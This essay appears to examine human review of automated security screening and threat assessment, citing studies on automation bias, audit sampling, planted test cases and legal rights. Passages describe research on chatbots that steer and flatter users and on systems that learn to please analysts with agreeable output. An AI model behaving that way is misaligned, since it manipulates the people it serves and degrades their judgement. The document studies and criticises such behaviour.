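The Pentagon applied the idea to its own workforce more than a decade ago. Software approved people whose background checks found nothing of concern, and staff decided the rest. DVIDS's *Reforms Improve DOD’s Security Clearance Process, Official Says* reports that the department decided 110,000 cases electronically in one year, 24 per cent of its applications for secret clearance. A senior official told Congress that decisions now took as little as seven days.

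### Who bears the mistakes

The uneven design keeps software from wrongly refusing harmless applicants, but no one reviews a dangerous applicant who raised no alert. An approval can also rest on a check that no one made, because when an ETIAS national unit consults another country about a hit, that country's failure to reply within 60 hours counts as a favourable opinion.

Predictable approvals also help attackers who plan ahead. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how a terrorist group could defeat an airline-screening system that picked passengers by profile. Without knowing the profile, the group could send its members on several harmless flights, note which ones the screeners never picked, and use those members for the attack.

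On the other side, harmless people have to wait for an official. A long delay can have the same effect as a refusal if they miss a wedding or lose a job offer in the meantime. ETIAS limits this with deadlines. Officials have 96 hours to decide or ask for more documents. The applicant then has ten days to send them, and officials have another 96 hours. An interview is a last resort and takes longer.

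American clearance applicants have no such guarantee. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reported average waits of 156 days for secret clearances and 227 days for top secret ones in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. Those figures cover contractors' staff and leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many that needed a closer look. The wait arises mainly in the background investigation, so automating the final decision can't remove it.

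The slow queue may also burden some groups more than others. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that the board monitoring fundamental rights in the system advised against using nationality or home city as risk indicators, because they can stand in for race. For example, an indicator for living in Detroit would select mostly Black Americans, even though the application form includes nothing about race.

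Applicants can rarely show that this has happened to them. A University of Toronto study, covered in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, compared the Canadian department's own assessment of its system with thousands of posts on immigration forums. Applicants who had been refused or delayed often could not tell whether software had sorted their files. They cannot learn this from an official statement that a person makes every refusal. An officer may also treat the absence of an automatic approval as a warning, even when the software recommends nothing.

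### Checking a sample of the cleared cases

An agency can estimate how often its software wrongly clears people by having analysts review a random sample of cleared cases. The sample has to be random because analysts who pick only the files that look odd won't learn how often the software is wrong about the rest. Supervisors can mix the sampled cases into the ordinary queue so that analysts don't know which ones the software cleared.

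As a rough rule, if analysts check a sample of *n* cases and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If they checked 3,000 files and found no errors, that would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. At five minutes a file, the work would take about 250 hours. That is feasible, but the result is not very reassuring, because an error rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 9,700 mistakes among 9.7 million automatic approvals.

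These checks work well for mistakes that are visible in a file, such as a missed name match or a wrongly programmed rule, but they will hardly ever find an attacker. In the invented example, the software missed one threat among almost 10 million travellers without an alert, and a random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including that person. An analyst who opened that person's file might still see nothing wrong.

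The alerts that analysts dismissed are a much better place to look. These roughly 9,510 alerts included 10 real threats, so threats were about 10,000 times as common among them as among travellers without an alert. Another analyst who checked a random tenth of the dismissed alerts would come across one threat on average, in about 79 hours. An agency should therefore take a large share of its sample from dismissed alerts and cases just below the threshold, and a smaller share from everyone else.

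The smaller share is still necessary because analysts need it to judge whether the alerts are useful. If they find false statements in 3 per cent of the applications that the software refers and in 2.5 per cent of a random sample, the software is doing little better than chance. Without the sample, the 3 per cent might look like a success. A random sample also makes trial runs like those Chakrabarti and Strauss described less useful, because someone who passed five times may still face a check on the sixth.

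Random checks burden people who gave no reason for suspicion. For paper checks, an agency can avoid most of this burden by approving the applicant first and examining the file afterwards. ETIAS allows this in principle, since officials can cancel an authorisation after the software has issued it. A check after a passenger has landed is too late to stop an attack on that flight, but it can still reveal a fault in the screening before a later attack.

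### At the bottom of the queue

Ranking cases can leave some people unexamined even though no one has cleared them. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analysed two ways of sharing out scarce public services such as housing. Officials using strict ranking serve the highest-ranked group first and move down until the supply runs out, while fixed shares give every group a set part of the total.

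The same mathematics applies to tips from the public. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips and software sorts them into three groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that analysts read when they have time for 400 tips and when staff cuts reduce that to 200. Under fixed shares, analysts spend 45 per cent of their time on the high group, 40 per cent on the medium group and 15 per cent on the low group.

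| Group | Tips | Strict ranking, time for 400 | Strict ranking, time for 200 | Fixed shares, time for 400 | Fixed shares, time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| Medium | 300 | 67% | 0% | 53% | 27% |
| Low | 500 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 6% |

With strict ranking, analysts never read a low-ranked tip, and the cut in staff affects only the medium group. Moon and Guha show that relative gaps between groups of people can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if officials treat everyone at the same rank alike. If tips from one neighbourhood tend to score low, perhaps because callers there write in a second language, its residents lose protection first. The software's mistakes about these residents also stay hidden, because no one reads the tips that would expose the errors.

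Fixed shares avoid the zeros, but after the cut analysts would leave 110 high-ranked tips unread while they read 30 low-ranked ones. That is a poor use of their time if the ranking is even moderately good. A reasonable compromise is to follow the ranking for most of the day's reading and pick a small part, perhaps one tip in twenty, at random from the rest. The office can also raise a tip's rank the longer it waits, so that new arrivals do not keep pushing it down.

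William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas, showed in 2009 that when officials see the same travellers repeatedly, always checking those with the highest risk scores wastes effort on the same harmless people. If the agency keeps no record of past checks, it finds rare offenders fastest by selecting travellers in proportion to the square root of their risk. Someone with 100 times the average risk would then face 10 times as many checks as the average traveller. The result relies on accurate risk scores, which no one has for terrorism, but it gives officials a reason to check low-scoring travellers occasionally even if they trust the scores.

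## What makes a human review effective?

Even a sensible division of work leaves analysts with thousands of alerts, and the design of the review affects how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Nearly all of the proposed remedies take time, and most aim to stop reviewers from relying too heavily on the software's answer without making them ignore it.

### Answering before the machine does

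An agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's result. An analyst who has already written "different woman" has a reason to look again when the software reports a match, whereas one who sees "match" first may look only for confirmation. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 199 people online to test three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

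| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people avoid the AI's mistakes, but people without any AI avoided them far better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. When the AI was right, accuracy works out at about 72 per cent with immediate suggestions and 67 per cent with forcing. People who liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer.

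A more recent experiment found no benefit from forcing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices while talking to a chatbot that tried to steer them. A brief warning at the right moment cut the share of steered recommendations they followed from 72 to 54 per cent. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63 per cent, not reliably different from the share with no warning. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier work in which forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

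Alerts pose another problem, because an analyst whose queue contains only alerts knows before opening a file that the system flagged the case. The agency can reduce this problem by mixing its random sample of cleared cases into the same queue.

### What the screen shows

A screen can describe a risk without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, and trained an AI to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

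Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians called the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same AI only flagged a call for "risk of violence", the bias disappeared. But flags from an unbiased AI also had no detectable effect on participants who were not clinicians, so this design can weaken good advice as well as bad. The experiment did not measure whether the decisions were right.

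For Yekaterina Orlova's second alert, the screen could go further by withholding the recommendation "refer for questioning" and listing only the facts behind it, such as a one-way ticket bought that day. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that the reasons shown in such designs still support only the machine's choice. A fairer screen would also show facts that point the other way, such as ten years of similar family visits.

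Explaining an AI's recommendation has generally not helped people judge whether to accept it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on product reviews and law-school admission questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Green cites an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) looked at 16 sets of results with explained advice and found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

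An experiment with intelligence staff was more encouraging. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes how imagery analysts counted four-door cars in blurry satellite pictures. One group saw a single AI estimate. The other saw estimates from six models, with statistics on how well each fitted the data, and had to work out which was best. The second group miscounted by about four cars on average, compared with six in the first. They did not follow the AI more closely, so they probably did better because they worked harder. If so, the detailed display helped more by forcing them to think than by explaining the estimates. Only 47 of the 75 analysts finished the study, which makes the result less certain.

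Showing reviewers the software's confidence made no detectable difference in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. A bare number can also be ambiguous. A risk score of 80 might mean that 80 in 100 such travellers are threats, or only that the traveller scored higher than 80 per cent of the others. "About 1 in 100 alerts like this proved correct" is clearer, though an agency can calculate this figure for identity matches but not for intent. The format should also stay the same, because Hood found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the wording changed between practice and the real task, for example from "likely" to "75-percent probability".

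### Training, time and reasons

Warnings about AI error seem to help somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026) found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, but Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Training on a tool's particular failures gives reviewers something specific to look for. If a model tends to treat reordered names as different people, as one of Huyut's models did, analysts can check the order of the names first. The agency has to repeat the training whenever it changes the model, because a new model may fail in other ways.

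More time per case should reduce reliance on the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it on average, whether or not it was better than their own. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure. But doubling the five minutes allowed for each of the 10,099 alerts in the invented example would take another 842 hours.

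Requiring written reasons can stop reviewers from accepting recommendations too quickly. If reviewers must give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for rejecting them, as ETIAS will require and Britain's IPIC reportedly does not, agreeing is no longer quicker, and auditors can compare the reasons for each. The requirement may not make decisions more accurate, since written responses brought no detectable benefit in *AI Watchdog* and busy staff soon learn to paste in stock phrases. A short form where analysts state which fact decided the case and where they found it would be harder to fill in without checking the evidence.

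### A second opinion, and the freedom to disagree

EU law requires two people to confirm some biometric matches. But a second person who sees the first one's decision may simply endorse it, so Berger and colleagues examined an arrangement that keeps the judgements separate. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, decides.

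Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the machine. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the arrangement is:

*h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, only the person is right, and only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the second person has to choose correctly. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the final decision is right 92.8 per cent of the time, which is better than either a person or the machine alone.

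Real errors are not independent, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues therefore recombined more than 41,000 existing human judgements on ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest. The arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements:

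| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice ended up right | Independent second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which was usually a mistake because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. But when the AI was wrong, the share of correct decisions was about 12 percentage points lower under the independent arrangement than with ordinary advice. That is a serious drawback for an agency that employs reviewers mainly to catch the software's errors. The arrangement also needs a second person who is reasonably good at the task in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

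Hiding the software's answer from a second reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A reviewer who has used the same tool for years may therefore share its mistakes without seeing its output.

Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable override will not end their careers. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man after a false face recognition match that officers could have caught. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, the police chief called their work "sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers had made a mistake, but the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

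An agency can protect staff by judging an override on what the reviewer knew at the time and by investigating wrongful detentions as seriously as wrongful releases. If managers investigate only the releases, reviewers will learn to accept every alert. These protections may also shield careless reviewers unless the agency tests how well reviewers work.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports already run such tests on baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener raises the alarm or lets the bag through, the display shows that the image contained a fictional threat. The agency learns how often each screener finds the inserted threats, and screeners get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

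The test images also make threats appear on the screen more often. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe's group found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. An agency still has to collect the test results, and GAO found in 2016 that the TSA's national data from its image tests were incomplete.

To use the method for alerts about people, an agency would plant test files in the analysts' ordinary queue. Some should be true matches that look doubtful, such as a listed man under a Turkish spelling of his Arabic name. Others should be mistakes by the software, such as a high-scoring match between two men whose fathers' names differ, to test whether analysts catch them. Analysts would recognize a file about an invented person with no travel history as a test, so testers could start from old cases with known answers and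 change the identifying details. The system would also have to stop an analyst's decision on a planted case from reaching an airport or another database.

In the invented example, planting 500 true matches among the 10,099 alerts would raise the share of true matches from 1 to about 6 per cent and add about 42 hours of work. Rating individual analysts takes time because small samples give imprecise results. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

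The method suits identity checks because the testers know who is who. To test judgements of intent, they would have to invent an attacker's file using the signs they believe attackers show. Passing would show that an analyst applies the agency's theory of attackers, which might be wrong.

### When the machine writes the summary

A language model can condense a 60-page file to half a page, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see what the model left out. Suppose a summary states that a man posted threats against a mosque and bought three large knives. Both statements are true, but the file also records that he had just started work as a cook. The reviewer could verify every sentence in the summary and still miss the fact that may explain the knives.

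Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics showed in 2025 that such differences can follow a pattern. Rickman made versions of 617 adults' care records that differed only in the person's gender, and had language models summarise them. Summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's health problems compared with men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Nobody could have noticed this from a single summary, because the difference appears only when the summaries of both versions are compared.

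Summaries can also turn a cautious statement into a firm one. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared thousands of AI summaries of scientific work with the originals and found that the models often stated broader conclusions than the researchers had. A similar error in a threat file would change "may have visited the camp" to "visited the camp". Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so an agency would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

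Links from each sentence to the source passage help with this second problem. If the model has to quote the passage, ordinary software can confirm that the words are in the file, and the reviewer can judge whether they support the claim. But links don't show what the model left out. To find omissions, the agency could require an entry for every item on a fixed list, such as the TRAP-18, with evidence for it, evidence against it or "nothing found". It could also have analysts read a random sample of files in full and count the important facts missing from the summaries.

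Software that learns from its users can gradually reinforce their suspicions. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, considers systems that select reports for intelligence analysts and learn from their clicks or ratings. An analyst who suspects a certain group opens more reports about it, so the software supplies more of them and the group looks more important. The analyst may then request more intelligence on the group, which also changes what the agency collects.

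Stray draws on simulations and research on commercial systems, not measurements from an intelligence agency. Stray's argument is mostly about selecting reports, but a model trained on analysts' approval could learn to write agreeable summaries in the same way. *Advice from artificial intelligence* warns that an AI adviser designed to suit its user's preferences could become an echo chamber. People may not notice when this happens. In an exploratory analysis in *AI Watchdog*, participants went along with the chatbot 77 per cent of the time when it flattered them, and flagged the flattery as manipulative only 4 per cent of the time.

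Stray proposes having people regularly rate a sample of the system's output against standards for good analysis, such as thoroughness and objectivity, instead of relying on clicks. This takes skilled staff away from other work. Stray also accepts that these ratings can make a system only as unbiased as a careful human analyst.

### Measuring the review

Hood recommends that managers measure how well the person and the AI perform together, because an algorithm's error rates do not show how it changes people's decisions. How often reviewers agree with the algorithm does not show this either. In a London police trial of live face recognition that Green cites, officers judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

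Three figures describe a review much better. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right. The spoiling rate, *s*, is the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. If the machine alone has accuracy *m*, the accuracy of the pair is:

*m* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*) × *c*

Reviewers who catch most of a machine's errors can still make the results less accurate if the machine is usually right, because they see many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a name matcher is right 95 per cent of the time and reviewers correct 80 per cent of its errors. If they also wrongly change 2 per cent of its right answers, the final answers are right 97.1 per cent of the time. If they wrongly change 6 per cent, accuracy is 93.3 per cent, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without them. The break-even point is about 4 per cent.

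The pair's accuracy can mislead when nearly all alerts are false. In the invented example, a reviewer who dismissed all 10,099 alerts would be right 99 per cent of the time but would release all 99 threats. The correction rate would be 100 per cent, and only the spoiling rate, also 100 per cent, would show the failure. An agency should therefore report all three figures and count wrongful clearances separately from wrongful refusals. It can calculate them from cases where the right answer is known, such as planted cases and identity checks that a fingerprint later settled.

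### Should agencies have to prove it first?

Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency adopts a tool. He argues that policies on "meaningful" oversight require three things that seldom work. Reviewers must be free to override the software, but most officials already are, and they often override it badly. They must understand the system, but explanations tend not to help. They must weigh all the evidence themselves, but people give more weight to whatever the software emphasises, often without realising it. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

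Green proposes two stages. First, an agency would justify in writing why the decision suits an algorithm, and show by experiment that its staff can provide the planned oversight. It would start with laypeople, who are cheaper to test, then repeat the trials with practitioners and keep monitoring after the launch. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. By that standard, agencies could largely automate name matching but probably could not use software that predicts terrorist intent.

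One reply is that better design can make oversight work. Green accepts that some improvement is possible and cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but the gains were modest. Berger and colleagues offer a stronger version of the reply. They agree that people cannot tell good advice from bad, so they designed an arrangement that does not require people to do so.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that people in the loop serve several purposes, only one of which is correcting errors. An official may also be there to slow a process down or to take responsibility for the result. A trial that measured only accuracy would miss these benefits. But an agency that relies on them should say so and not promise that the official will catch the software's mistakes.

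Green also applies his burden of proof unevenly. An agency that can't show that its reviewers improve on a terrorism model has to fall back on unaided officials, whose accuracy nobody has shown either. His best answer is that a new tool can repeat one error across millions of cases, which is a reason to test it before use. The agency could at least test officials on the same planted cases with and without the software. Secrecy need not prevent outside approval, since a legislative committee with security clearance could examine the results in private.

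## Must a person decide even if the machine is more accurate?

Agencies mainly employ reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, and a much better machine would remove that reason. Suppose an agency tries a new system on the 10,099 alerts in the invented example. Its analysts had dismissed 10 of the 99 real threats and passed on 500 harmless people. The new system dismisses 5 threats and passes on 250 harmless people, and letting an analyst change its answers only adds mistakes. Nobody has shown that software can judge intent this well. But if it could, keeping the analysts in charge would mean five more missed threats and 250 more wrongly suspected travellers for every 10 million people screened. Anyone arguing for a human decision would have to justify those extra errors.

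### The case for the machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered government decisions such as bail and welfare and found no justification for a general right to have a person decide. He argues that where people and software can both do a task, software often makes fewer errors. People's reasoning is also hard to examine, and officials make many decisions, such as street stops, without stating reasons. A human decision does not always show more respect either, since an official may take a dislike to an applicant who would have found a machine less humiliating.

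Insisting on human judgement can also preserve human bias and error. In 2005 the US Supreme Court began to let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had been binding, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes under public pressure. The people who chose the pipes instead found far fewer bad ones. Software can be biased too, but Huq points out that officials can correct a program centrally, which they can't do with the prejudices of thousands of colleagues.

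Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments based on human error leave out. This is plausible, but an analyst with five minutes for each file might not weigh those considerations either.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system could not rely on flawed training data, and it would have to meet the industry's usual performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where past data are too scarce, there is nothing measurable to predict, or the decision is partly moral. Records of would-be attackers are so scarce that his argument supports automated predictions of terrorism much less than it supports automated name matching or bail decisions. The imagined system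 avoids this limit only because the example assumes it is accurate.

### Judged on her own case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends individual justice. Its moral premise is that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Its factual premise is that only human judgement can do this. On this view, even a very accurate risk score would be inadequate, because it describes how people like Yekaterina Orlova have behaved.

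The strongest objection is that people generalise too. An officer who finds a traveller's last-minute ticket suspicious is thinking of other travellers. If the traveller says her father is in hospital, her answer clears her because people with a parent in hospital usually have an innocent reason to hurry. An officer with no beliefs about other people could not interpret that answer.

A weaker version of the argument survives this objection, namely that a person can recognise that an unusual fact matters even though no rule mentions it. This difference from software was clearest when programs read a fixed set of fields and gave the same score to everyone with the same entries. A language model can also read a letter from the hospital, so it is no longer obvious that only a person could take the unusual fact into account.

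Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to be treated as an individual differently. She thinks it permits statistical prediction but restricts which facts officials may count against someone. People must be able to know which facts count and to avoid them by choice, and they should not face extra suspicion for traits they did not choose. Some inputs to criminal risk tools seem to fail this test, including parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence, which Dancy (2026) lists in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*. Mental disorder, an item on the TRAP-18, also seems to fail it. But an expert who fills in the TRAP-18 by hand relies on the same fact, so replacing the software with a person would not solve the problem. Jorgensen's test is also hard for security agencies to meet, because if travellers know that a one-way ticket raises suspicion,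 attackers know it too.

Huq illustrates a related worry about statistical evidence with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees that the screen is blue would have noticed if it were another colour, but someone who knows only the proportion would not. Huq thinks this difference matters when officials blame someone for a past act, but much less when they predict. The American watch list covers both past acts and future plans. For an accusation about the past, a message that the suspect wrote is better evidence than a resemblance to other offenders. But software can read the message too, so this is a reason to require that kind of evidence, whether a person or software weighs it.

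### A chance to be heard

Orlova knows that her father is in hospital, but no database records it. The argument from being heard is that she should be able to tell this to someone with the power to act on it. One reason is accuracy, since a system that is right more often than analysts can still be wrong about her if it lacks this fact. The other is respect, which would matter even if her explanation changed nothing.

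Huq discusses a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq objects that appeals would also help people the software was right to refuse. A reviewer can't easily tell them from people it wrongly refused, and whether someone appeals may depend more on money and education than on the strength of their case. Appeals could therefore add more errors than they remove, and in threat assessment one of those errors might free an attacker. Huq would rather improve the system's data so that it gets such cases right the first time.

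That remedy works for facts that officials can record in advance, but they cannot record this morning's hospital admission until someone asks about it. Software could ask Orlova and check her answer with the hospital. If accuracy is the only concern, she needs a way to add facts that can change the result, and a program might provide it. Respect is a better reason to have a person listen, though Huq suspects that wanting a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference.

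Public opinion may matter here. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have justified them partly by broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But such support can change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time call for decisions by AI.

An agency could make its analysts much better at catching the software's errors without giving Orlova a hearing, telling her anything or asking her a question. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system, but that it matters just as much whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is a philosophical argument about choices that shape people's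 lives and has no evidence from security agencies, but its criticism still applies to them.

Ji also observes that the ways to challenge an algorithm usually don't let people dispute its target. Orlova may be able to prove that she isn't the listed woman but have no way to object to a rule that treats travel to a whole region as suspicious.

### Someone to answer for it

When a government stops a traveller, someone should be able to explain why and take the blame if it was wrong. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't resign or stand trial. According to the argument from answerability, a person must therefore make the decision.

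The danger is that the person who signs had little control over the result. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators relied on the level in a tank that stayed full. They wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that didn't show the operators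 what they most needed to know.

A reviewer who sees only a score could end up in the same position. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs or revises the ruling, and the department investigates any disagreement. The claimant would know who signed the ruling, but a referee who spent five minutes on it might struggle to explain it. The prospect of an investigation also gives the referee a reason to agree with the draft.

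Blaming the reviewer makes even less sense if the machine is more accurate, because the reviewer would usually do best to accept its answer. The officials who chose the system, its data and its threshold had more control, and they could publish its error rates and explain individual results on request. But if a whole department shares responsibility, it is easy for nobody to take it, so a named official should accept it before the system goes into use.

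*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European right of that name "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. It proposes involving people before, after and above the loop instead of relying only on a person in it. For an airport system, some officials could approve the rules in advance, others could hear complaints, and auditors could have the power to suspend the system.

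### Officials who can refuse

The remaining argument for having a person decide gets stronger as the machine becomes more accurate. Suppose a president orders an agency to treat attendance at lawful protests as a sign of terrorism. A more accurate system would identify more of the protesters, and auditors checking its error rates would find nothing wrong.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that presidents have always depended on people to carry out their orders. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and they may fear prosecution under a later president. They also have their own moral commitments, and some leak what they know. Software has none of these reasons to resist, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI to be obedient unless the law requires otherwise.

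Automation could also remove ordinary leniency. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts enforcement against them. Today officials lack the staff to pursue every case, which leaves room for mercy. Lawmakers also set harsh penalties on the assumption that minor violations would mostly go unpunished. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement might be more consistent, accurate and just than enforcement by fallible officials.

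History gives reasons to doubt human restraint. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq as scandals that became public because people spoke up, but people also committed those abuses. In a much milder example, ICE officers resisted only weakly when their software's advice changed in 2017, though that was a change of policy and not an order to commit a crime.

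Even so, this check doesn't have to work every time. If an unlawful programme needs hundreds of people, one who refuses or leaks may be enough to expose it.

Developers could also build software that refuses illegitimate orders. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that reliably did this might be a better safeguard than a frightened junior officer. But a government could buy or train a model without that instruction, and every copy would then comply. Replacing thousands of officials with compliant ones would be slower and much harder to hide.

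### What each argument requires

A person could decide every case, hear appeals, or take responsibility for the system as a whole. The arguments support different roles:

| Argument | Human role it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Deciding every case that goes against someone | Individual attention only on appeal would favour people who are able to appeal |
| Being heard | Hearing appeals | People whom the system clears have nothing to contest |
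| Answerability | Taking responsibility for the system | Those who choose and adjust it have the most control |
| Restraint | Carrying out every search, arrest and detention | Someone has to be in a position to refuse |

Individual justice is the only argument for having a person judge the threat in every adverse case. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself be unjust, so offering it only to travellers with good English and time to complain would not be enough. But the objection that people also generalise weakens the argument considerably, and the argument may not justify five more missed threats and 250 more false suspicions.

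Restraint also requires a person to be involved whenever the state uses force, but that person doesn't have to judge threats better than the machine. An officer can accept that a protester attended the rally and still refuse to arrest her for it.

An appeal is sufficient only if it can still undo the harm. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Orlova would still have missed her connection if she won an appeal a month later, so someone should hear her case at the airport. A man can't have a hearing before he is put under secret surveillance, because it would warn him if he were planning an attack. An independent official with access to his file could contest the decision for him, but would not know the facts that only he could supply.

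## What does the law require?

Several governments require a person to review at least some threat assessments. Their rules differ on how much influence software can have before review is required, what the reviewer has to do, and how much the person under suspicion may find out. In the European Union these rules are law, and courts can set aside national legislation that conflicts with them. In the United States most are White House instructions to agencies, and a later president can cancel them, as Donald Trump did with one set in June 2026.

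### The EU's passenger-data ruling

The leading European judgment on human review of security software concerns airline passenger screening. A Belgian civil-liberties group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the EU directive behind that law, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

The directive calls the patterns that the software looks for "pre-determined criteria", and the court took the word "pre-determined" literally. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. For example, the ruling forbids a model that retrains itself every night on the day's arrests and starts giving more weight to tickets bought with cash without an official's approval. If developers train the model once and officials approve the result before anyone uses it,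 the ban may not apply. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the ban's exact scope debatable in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

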